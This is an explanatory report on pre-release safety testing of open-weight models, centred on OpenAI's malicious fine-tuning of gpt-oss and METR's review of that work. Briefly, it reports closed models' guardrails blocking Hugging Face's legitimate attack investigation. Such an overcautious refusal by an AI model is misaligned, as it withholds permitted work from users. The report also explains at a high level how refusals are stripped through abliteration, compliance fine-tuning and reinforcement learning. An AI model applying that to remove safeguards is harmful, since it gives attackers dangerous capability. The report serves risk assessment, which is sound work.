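# How much elicitation effort safety tests of open-weight AI models need before release

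## Why do pre-release tests have to modify the model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and hold what the model has learned. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are families of open-weight language models. A closed-weight model such as Anthropic's Claude stays on servers under its developer's control, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface.

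Before releasing a model, developers may test whether it could help someone do severe harm, especially through biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated assessments, in which the model answers questions or works through multi-step tasks; red-teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand; and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. One automated assessment, the VCT, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory know-how.

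Each method yields a result only for the version of the model that the testers had. The public will use roughly that version of a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, strip out its refusals or connect it to new tools. A test that doesn't account for these changes may understate the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires an analysis of the harm it could do after hostile retraining. It adds that rigorous ways of estimating that worst case are still lacking.

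### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that serves a model from its own machines can add protections outside the model. It can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and withdraw or replace a model that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why none of these protections carries over reliably to open weights. For example, a developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and many users may want it, but the filter is a separate program, so anyone running the model on their own hardware can leave it out.

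Developers also lose the ability to monitor how people use a model when they release its weights. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* pointed out soon afterwards that the company could do this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. An open-weight model can run on a private computer with no internet connection, in which case its developer has no record of what people ask it.

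The developer also can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version too flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, existing copies would still work.

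Takedowns by the hosting site do little better, judging by 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose safety training was deliberately removed. Other users repackage each model 2.4 times on average, in compressed formats that run on consumer hardware, under separate accounts and partly on separate sites. One account that had published 936 of these copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of them remain elsewhere. A developer who discovers a hazard a month after release therefore has few ways to act on it, which makes testing before release especially important.

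The only safeguard included in the weights is the model's training to decline harmful requests, and the user can undo that training by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning (further training on additional data) can remove the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious. Many existing defences fail after very little fine-tuning.

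The freedom to modify a model is also much of the reason to release its weights. It lets outside researchers study capable models directly and lets users adapt them to work that a closed model's safeguards obstruct. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to reverse-engineer the attack. Their guardrails blocked these attempts, apparently because they misclassified the investigation as an exploit, so the company turned to open-weight models for help. CBS News also describes a letter from the same month in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights while conceding that they carry "real and distinct risks".

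### Refusal and capability

A test score can reflect a model's refusal to do a task or its ability to do it, and the two are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For an open-weight model, the key condition is whether its safety training is still in effect.

Suppose a developer gives two models, A and B, the same 100 multiple-choice questions about hazardous laboratory work. Both refuse every question and score 0. The developer then removes the refusals and repeats the test. Model A gets 26 right, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Model B gets 72 right, while human specialists average 60. Neither model learned any biology between the tests. The first test didn't reveal this difference because it measured only refusals. If the developer also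 trained both models on relevant scientific material, A might reach 35 and B 78. An attacker would have to supply most of the knowledge needed to make A dangerous, but B already has that knowledge.

The arithmetic is simple. If a model declines a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the remainder right, its raw score is

S = (1 − r) × a

When *r* is 1, the score is 0 whatever the value of *a*. When *r* is smaller, evaluators still cannot reliably work out *a* from the score. A score of 0.3 from a model that refused half the questions implies an accuracy of 0.6 on the half it answered, but a safety-trained model tends to refuse the questions that matter most to the test, and its accuracy on the harmless ones may not carry over to them. It is better to modify the model so that it stops refusing, then ask every question. Careless modification can damage a model's general ability,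 so evaluators also need to run an ordinary benchmark before and after to check that a low score is not simply a result of the damage.

Something like the invented case happened in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. The released model scored 0.0 on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused them, and it passed the expert human baseline after further training. Earlier reports on open-weight releases gave the rate at which a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, write that this practice had "one key flaw", which was that it studied only the released version. Refusal rates are still worth reporting because they help predict what a casual user will get from an unaltered copy, but they give almost no information about what someone willing to alter the model could get from it.

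### The means of elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the target as a score that reflects what the model would likely be able to do after about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". Under-elicitation means that the test result falls below what a determined user could get the model to do. Some elicitation methods change the model's weights and others don't.

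Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the least effort. An evaluator rewords the request, adds worked examples or asks the model to reason step by step. Jailbreaking is prompting designed to get past safeguards. But according to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), prompting does not reliably bring out a model's best performance, even when the model has the capability.

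Evaluators can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a scaffold, which is a program that passes results back to the model and lets it take many actions in a row. With these, a model that cannot recall a fact may be able to look it up, and one that writes faulty code may be able to run it, read the error and try again.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer, or the most common one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. This helps an attacker only if he can recognise the right answer. In a hacking exercise he usually can, because the break-in either works or fails. With a laboratory protocol, he may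 only be able to check by doing the experiment.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The evaluator collects prompts paired with the desired answers and trains the model until such answers become more probable. Much of this subject turns on how long that training lasts, so the vocabulary needs some care. Software breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A batch is the group of examples that the training program processes together. From each batch the program calculates how to alter every weight so as to reduce the model's error, and then makes one update, which is a training step:

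new weights = old weights − η × g

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction of weight change that raises the error fastest and how steep that rise is. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the update. The model barely changes if the rate is too low, and an update can destroy abilities it already had if the rate is too high. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

If an evaluator has 6,400 examples averaging 500 tokens each and uses batches of 32, one epoch takes 200 steps. Two epochs take 400 steps and process 6.4 million tokens. With batches of 4, the same 400 steps would cover only 1,600 examples, a quarter of one epoch. The number of steps is therefore an incomplete measure of effort, and comparing studies that report it also requires their batch sizes.

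Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full table of changes would have about 16.8 million entries. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices whose product has the same dimensions. If the thin side is 16 wide, the two hold 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% of the full table. This lets people with modest hardware fine-tune models, but it limits what form the change can take.

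In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires no example answers, so it suits skills where success is easy to check but good examples are hard to write. It generally takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning because the model must generate many attempts.

Several of these techniques can remove a model's refusals. Testers can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, reward it for complying, or use abliteration, which suppresses the patterns in its internal activity that go with refusing. Abliteration edits the model directly and teaches it nothing new, so in the invented case it would have exposed model B's knowledge but done almost nothing for model A.

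No single technique shows everything an attacker could get a model to do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* notes that fine-tuning alone does not estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds, or very large training runs that teach a model new capabilities. A serious attacker would combine methods, so an evaluator trying to match one has to as well.

### How common modified models are

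Testing modified models matters more because, by 2026, removing a model's refusals was neither rare nor difficult. In May of that year, the Financial Times used Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about toxins that the original had declined, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the story as carried by The Irish Times. The test examined whether the model would answer, and the newspaper published no grading of the answers' accuracy. Google responded that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch.

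Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those stripped of safeguards by other methods. Around the start of October, CBS News reported more than 8,000 results for the search term "abliterated".

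Searching for a phrase finds whatever uploaders label with it, including repackaged copies of the same model. 10a Labs tried to separate originals from copies in its survey, which found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with the removal of safeguards by any method from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merged models and training datasets. The number of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after Heretic, which removes safeguards with one command, appeared in late 2025. These figures are uncertain because a language model sorted the repositories in a single pass, nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, and the same weights can be counted more than once if they appear in several repositories.

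Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told the Financial Times in May that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. His count of models is hard to reconcile with the survey, whose monthly rates imply that about 1,500 were made by any method between the tool's release and early March, not counting copies. Heretic accounted for roughly half of the output. Growth in the spring or the inclusion of copies could explain some of the gap, but his number deserves less trust than the survey because it is a developer's claim about his own product.

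The quality of the alterations varies. 10a Labs cite an earlier profile of 8,608 uncensored models by Sokhansanj (2025), in which the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A version that the company Venice.ai commissioned from an experienced modifier reportedly refuses only 2.2%. An evaluator who only matches the average hobbyist will therefore underestimate what an experienced modifier can achieve. Users also no longer need to alter models themselves. In September 2026, SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* described a start-up that sells browser access to altered open-weight models, with offensive security testing as its stated purpose.

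These reports justify removing refusals before a test. Any capable open-weight model will probably circulate without them soon after release (Weidmann says he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes), so a score that depends on refusals describes a version that many users will never run. The evidence for modifying the model further is weaker. The counts mostly concern refusals, and they give little indication of how many people have the data, money and skill to train a model towards expert performance in a dangerous field. Evaluators must use their judgement about how far to imitate such a person, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there is no clear boundary, since there will always be another way to improve a model's score. Evaluators still have to decide how much effort to spend on elicitation, which methods to use, and what checks would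 show that the result holds beyond the particular test.

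## What did OpenAI do to gpt-oss before releasing it?

Before releasing gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, or MFT. It is the most fully documented case of a developer attacking its own open-weight model before release. There are three accounts of it. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiments at OpenAI, described them in their paper. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers many of the same tests and gives the company's conclusions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method at OpenAI's request and wrote the third account.

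The tests followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The framework covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The team did not try to maximise the model's skill at AI research, because it was far below the High level in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

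### The assumed attacker

The results of a worst-case test depend on how capable the testers assume the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in the dangerous field, and a compute budget of around seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train a downloaded copy much further.

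With a budget that large, the imagined attacker seems to fall short of a developer mainly in expertise. According to OpenAI, the original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. That estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

OpenAI simulated an attacker using its most effective internal techniques, some datasets that nobody outside the company has, and the same reinforcement learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few real attackers could match all of this. The team worked on a near-final version of the model, set to its highest level of reasoning effort. Most of the figures in the model card come from the release version, so they sometimes differ from the team's results by a few points.

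An attacker of this kind could stop the model from refusing and could also make it better at the dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues point out that the second change could even happen by accident, when someone trains the model for ordinary science or defensive security. OpenAI tested both changes, in that order.

### Removing the refusals

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI limited the model's knowledge by filtering hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data and cutting several biology datasets to about half their usual share. It then trained the model to decline unsafe requests, which limits only its answers, not its underlying knowledge.

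OpenAI undid the refusal training with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate on these prompts fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model also kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used the same process to make internal "helpful-only" versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

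OpenAI tested the refusal-free version separately so that the team could distinguish what the model already knew from what later training or tools added. Removing refusals, the first stage, is also the easiest part of the exercise for other people to copy, as the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face show.

### Training for biology

In the second stage, the team continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser, so that the model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests. The training data combined public and internal biology and chemistry question sets with browsing exercises from Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool. The team also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. In early experiments, the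 model had lagged furthest behind human experts at this kind of debugging.

Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which they see as a reason to treat the result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

OpenAI then gave the model four main tests. The human baselines come from people with doctorates in relevant fields, but the baselines differ from test to test, so "expert level" does not always mean the same thing.

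| Test | What it asks for | Human comparison | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the human score |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about know-how that is obscure outside the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two human scores |
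| ProtocolQA | Short answers that correct a serious error in a published lab procedure | 54% for strong experts; 42% for the median expert | Below both human scores |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers that correct an error in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the human score |

The trained model did well at recalling and explaining information, but fell short at working out why an experiment had gone wrong, even though the team had trained it specifically to do that.

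Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and that the extra biology training contributed less. Refusals mattered mainly on Gryphon Free Response, the only one of the four tests that the safety-trained model refused to any substantial degree, since the others ask about harmless laboratory work as a stand-in for the harmful kind. An unofficial online summary of the paper gives the model's score on that test as 0 as released, 62.5 without refusals, 66.9 with browsing added, and 71.5 after the biology training as well. These scores are only a rough guide, because another value in the summary contradicts the paper, but they fit the paper's description.

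#### How it compared with other models

OpenAI's argument relies largely on a comparison with o3, which the company had already judged to be below High in biology. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it should be below High too. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, OpenAI puts o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well. The disagreement is too small to affect the conclusion, but the conclusion does assume that OpenAI classified o3 correctly and that the tests cover the skills that matter.

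OpenAI also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The last two came out while the work was under way. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals but did not fine-tune them. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the group, though often not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within noise of all three on Gryphon Free Response. On TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the version without malicious fine-tuning beat all three by a statistically significant margin.

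Wallace and colleagues then compared rival open-weight models with the released gpt-oss without its browser, the closest match to how they had tested the rivals. On most of the tests, at least one rival already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests. Four were automated question sets on dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design problems, agent tasks and manual red-teaming. OpenAI reports that, based on all these tests, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 "in overall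 reliability and depth". This is compatible with the similar average scores, because a model can match another on short questions and still do worse on long ones.

OpenAI acknowledges some uncertainty in the margin over DeepSeek because of the browsing software SecureBio used for DeepSeek. SecureBio also finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI later ran its own tests and found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

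#### Two attempts to find more

Halving the biology data might have left a gap that an attacker could easily fill. To check, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general benchmark scores whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After removing refusals from both models, the team found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Wallace and colleagues infer that the reduction had little effect, and that an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting the data back.

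That inference is tentative. The comparison shows that halving the share of some datasets did little harm to the model's biology performance. It doesn't show what an attacker could gain by training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed, and Wallace and colleagues say elsewhere that such training could have raised their scores.

The team also tried giving the model more computing time per question by using consensus@k, which samples *k* answers and keeps the most common one. This did not improve the Tacit Knowledge score. Voting helps when the model picks the right answer more often than any other, but not every time. If it picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of a hundred answers is almost always right. If it picks a wrong option most often, voting makes the error more certain.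 The lack of improvement would be expected if most of the model's remaining mistakes were consistent ones caused by gaps in its knowledge.

### Training for cybersecurity

The same approach achieved very little in cybersecurity. OpenAI's main tests were capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The team trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model worked in a command-line environment with standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

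OpenAI ran each test challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Training appeared to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but Wallace and colleagues found that the new score was within the old one's confidence interval, so the gain may be noise. OpenAI reported that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

A second test used five cyber ranges, small simulated networks where a model must chain several steps together to complete an attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. The two OpenAI documents give different accounts of the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success, while OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario.

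Every model scored 0%, which is reassuring evidence that none has the skill of a security professional, who Wallace and colleagues expect could solve all five scenarios. The scores can't show whether the training made any difference, because a model could improve a good deal and still fail every scenario.

#### Why the training made so little difference

Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after end-to-end training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and a search found something that helped it make progress in only 4%. These figures are estimates because a second model classified the cases.

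The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, called tools incorrectly, and gave up too early on approaches that were working. These mistakes had little to do with hacking, and Wallace and colleagues describe them as failures of general agentic ability, the ability to carry out a long task through many actions. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in that ability before release, so it is unsurprising that 264 puzzles added little.

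This explanation is plausible. If general agentic skill was the bottleneck, though, better software around the model might have helped more than further training on hacking, and the team explored such software only briefly.

#### Other methods

The team tried three other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3. The team also tried having gpt-oss reword the solutions first, since a model may learn badly from text unlike its own. Neither version helped.

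OpenAI also used internal best-of-k sampling, in which the model proposed *k* possible next actions at every step and chose the one it rated best. This produced only minor gains, possibly because the method is limited by the model's own judgement and this model tended to abandon good ideas.

Finally, the team estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again many times. The formula for repeated sampling in the previous section assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails a puzzle once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues therefore fitted a curve with a correction:

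pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When it is 0.5, 400 attempts are worth only 20 independent ones, because the square root of 400 is 20. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 400 independent tries would make success almost certain, while 400 tries with α at 0.5 would succeed about 64% of the time. (These values are invented to show how the formula works.)

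The team extrapolated from a simple fitted curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They call this estimate naive. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system without being noticed probably could not.

Wallace and colleagues report that none of these additional methods raised scores by more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3. The four-point limit can't hold for retrying on the scale they describe. They put professional human level at 50% and indicate that gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts to reach even that, so the model was below 50% at the usual 12 attempts and would gain at least 25 points by the 367th. The limit is better read as applying only to the modest amounts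 of extra computation the team tried.

### Why the true worst case could be higher

Wallace and colleagues are frank that they may have missed the model's maximum, and they give several reasons:

- **Data.** Collecting good training data in these fields takes experts, and the team's datasets were fairly small and patchy. They included plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no real vulnerabilities that were unknown to the software's makers.
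- **Scaffolds.** The model had a browser or a terminal and not much else. Other researchers have improved results with scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to separate agents, or with specialised hacking software.
- **Knowledge.** Many dangerous abilities depend on knowing facts as well as on reasoning. The team did no further pre-training, so it did not find out what the model could do after studying the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

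All three would make the published scores too low. The attacker in the threat model has a seven-figure budget and can collect data, so they could attempt at least the first two. The experiments therefore give a good estimate of what OpenAI could get out of the model with a particular method in a limited time, but a weaker estimate of what that attacker could get out of it.

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, it did not put DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen through malicious fine-tuning, so it underestimated how dangerous they could be made. It tried to compensate in part by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to run on a DeepSeek model with browsing. The error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. This strengthens the claim that the release added little to what was already available, but it has no bearing on whether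 the model was below High. Wallace and colleagues warn against judging releases only by comparison with earlier ones, an issue discussed in a later section.

Some of the measurements were also noisy. Confidence intervals on several tests, particularly in cybersecurity, were a few percentage points wide, and many of the differences between models were no bigger. Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and nobody in this exercise measured how much the model would help a person in a laboratory.

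Wallace and colleagues describe the training only at a high level to avoid helping attackers. They chart how biology scores rose during the run, but their text doesn't give the number of training steps or the amount of money spent. When outside reviewers asked about costs, OpenAI left estimates for later. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the seven-figure budget the team used, or repeat the exercise on another model with the same effort.

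#### From the 2025 paper to the 2026 version

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 paper that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, with a revised abstract. The new abstract reports the same comparisons with o3 and with other open-weight models, but it no longer mentions the decision to release. Instead, Wallace and colleagues write that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". This is a claim readers can dispute, rather than a description of what happened inside the company. The new wording does not indicate a change in the findings.

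### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method before release: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and the results of applying the same method to o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR published its own account of the process on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release.

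OpenAI would consider only suggestions from METR that concerned catastrophic risk, that improved the elicitation or added tests, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The time limit probably ruled out remedies such as a large new dataset written by experts or another round of pre-training, which would address the biggest gaps that Wallace and colleagues list.

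OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker assumed in OpenAI's threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result. The start-up need not intend any harm, but less capable attackers could build on retraining they could never have paid for themselves.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. When discussing how OpenAI responded to one of its requests, METR had first referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. Readers therefore can't see how the paper changed on the point where the two organisations disagreed most.

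#### What OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test about errors in published procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten expert scores on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. That test therefore looked likely to decide whether a model counted as High, so a flaw in it could have changed the outcome.

The six urgent requests, and OpenAI's responses as METR describes them, were:

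- Check that the ProtocolQA results were robust. OpenAI corrected problems with an earlier version of the test and ran every model again.
- Train on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. OpenAI added the procedures with inserted errors.
- Show how scores change with more computation at the time of use. OpenAI published such a chart, including the flat result for voting.
- Spell out the compute, expertise and data that less well-resourced attackers might have. OpenAI added its description of the assumed attacker.
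- Report refusals before and after fine-tuning, and separate them from failures of ability. OpenAI added results for the version with only its refusals removed.
- Give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify them. OpenAI did this only in part.

METR counts the first five as implemented, and these changes were substantial. OpenAI added the data on inserted errors to the training, although Wallace and colleagues describe this as a response to their own early experiments. The separate refusal results let readers see where the biology gains came from.

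The total number of recommendations OpenAI adopted is less clear. According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17. METR's own table lists 8 as implemented: 5 of 7 on elicitation, 2 of 6 on additional tests, 0 of 1 on safeguards, and 1 of 3 requests for other information. The difference could be the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as only partly addressed.

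The model card doesn't give a separate total for METR. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called highly urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other two reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones must have come from them or been labeled differently. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions.

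OpenAI also explains why it turned down three urgent suggestions. The first was to use best-of-N scaffolding, another form of repeated sampling, across all the evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected limited gains from running everything again. That prediction may well be right, but the exercise was supposed to measure such gains. The second suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it is an imperfect representation of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because no other test supplied the same information. The third concerned how to count refusals when comparing open and closed models. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused most of these tests.

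#### The unpublished thresholds

The remaining dispute is about what score would have stopped the release. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level, including which human baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides by considering test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence as a whole. METR acknowledges that this matches the Preparedness Framework, which treats test scores as indications to weigh alongside other evidence.

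METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, meaning cut-offs it sets before seeing the results. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or the procedure for registering them. It gives some indicative figures in the model card, such as the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench, but does not explain how it combines results from several tests into a verdict.

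METR wanted OpenAI's criteria to be clear enough for others to examine, but it did not ask the company to give up its judgement. Deciding whether the criteria were right was outside METR's brief. A company has reasons to keep some room for judgement. A fixed rule would work badly if a model beat experts on a flawed test or fell just short on a good one, and publishing exact cut-offs could tempt developers to train models to just below them.

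The secrecy matters because even readers who accept every number in both documents can't work out what combination of scores would have changed the decision. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat human experts on one biology test, fell between two expert scores on another and lost on two more. Before OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench, o3 had beaten the experts on three out of four tests and still fell below High.

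METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same across releases. It recognises that this can be difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did here with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, it suggests that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, provided it shares them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

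## How do results change with the number of training steps?

Someone who downloads a model can train it for ten steps or ten thousand. To measure the effect, evaluators can pause an attack at intervals, perhaps every 100 steps, give the model the same test of dangerous knowledge, and plot the score against the number of steps. OpenAI charted such a curve for gpt-oss but left out the step count, so most of the evidence comes from researchers outside the large companies, who work with smaller models.

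The curve of test score against training steps starts at the released model's score, which may be zero if the model refuses every question. How steeply it rises depends on the training data, the learning rate and how much of the relevant knowledge the model already has. It usually levels off, either because the model has regained all the abilities the safeguard suppressed or because it has learned all it can from the data. The score can also fall if training damages the model.

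Developers can compare the attacked model with a copy of the same model that lacks the safeguard. Once the attacked model scores as well as the copy, the safeguard has stopped working. If the attacked model scores higher, the attack has added new capabilities.

Testing at a single training step can miss most of how results change during training. If a safeguard holds for 150 steps and then collapses, an evaluator who tests only after 100 steps will report that it held. Testing only after 1,000 steps will show that it failed, but not whether the attacker needed 20 steps or 900. If the score peaked at step 600 and then fell, the score at step 1,000 also understates the danger, because an attacker can save the model at step 600 and use that copy. A worst-case test should therefore report the highest score measured during training and the step where it occurred. If the score was still rising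 when training stopped, the highest score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could reach with more steps.

### Scoring the whole curve

Most evaluations of tamper resistance test a model only before and after the attack, according to Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a paper from a workshop at ICLR 2026. They propose a measure that covers everything in between, called the tamper resistance integral, or TRI. At each step *t* of an attack lasting *T* steps, the model gets a tamper resistance score, TRS:

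TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

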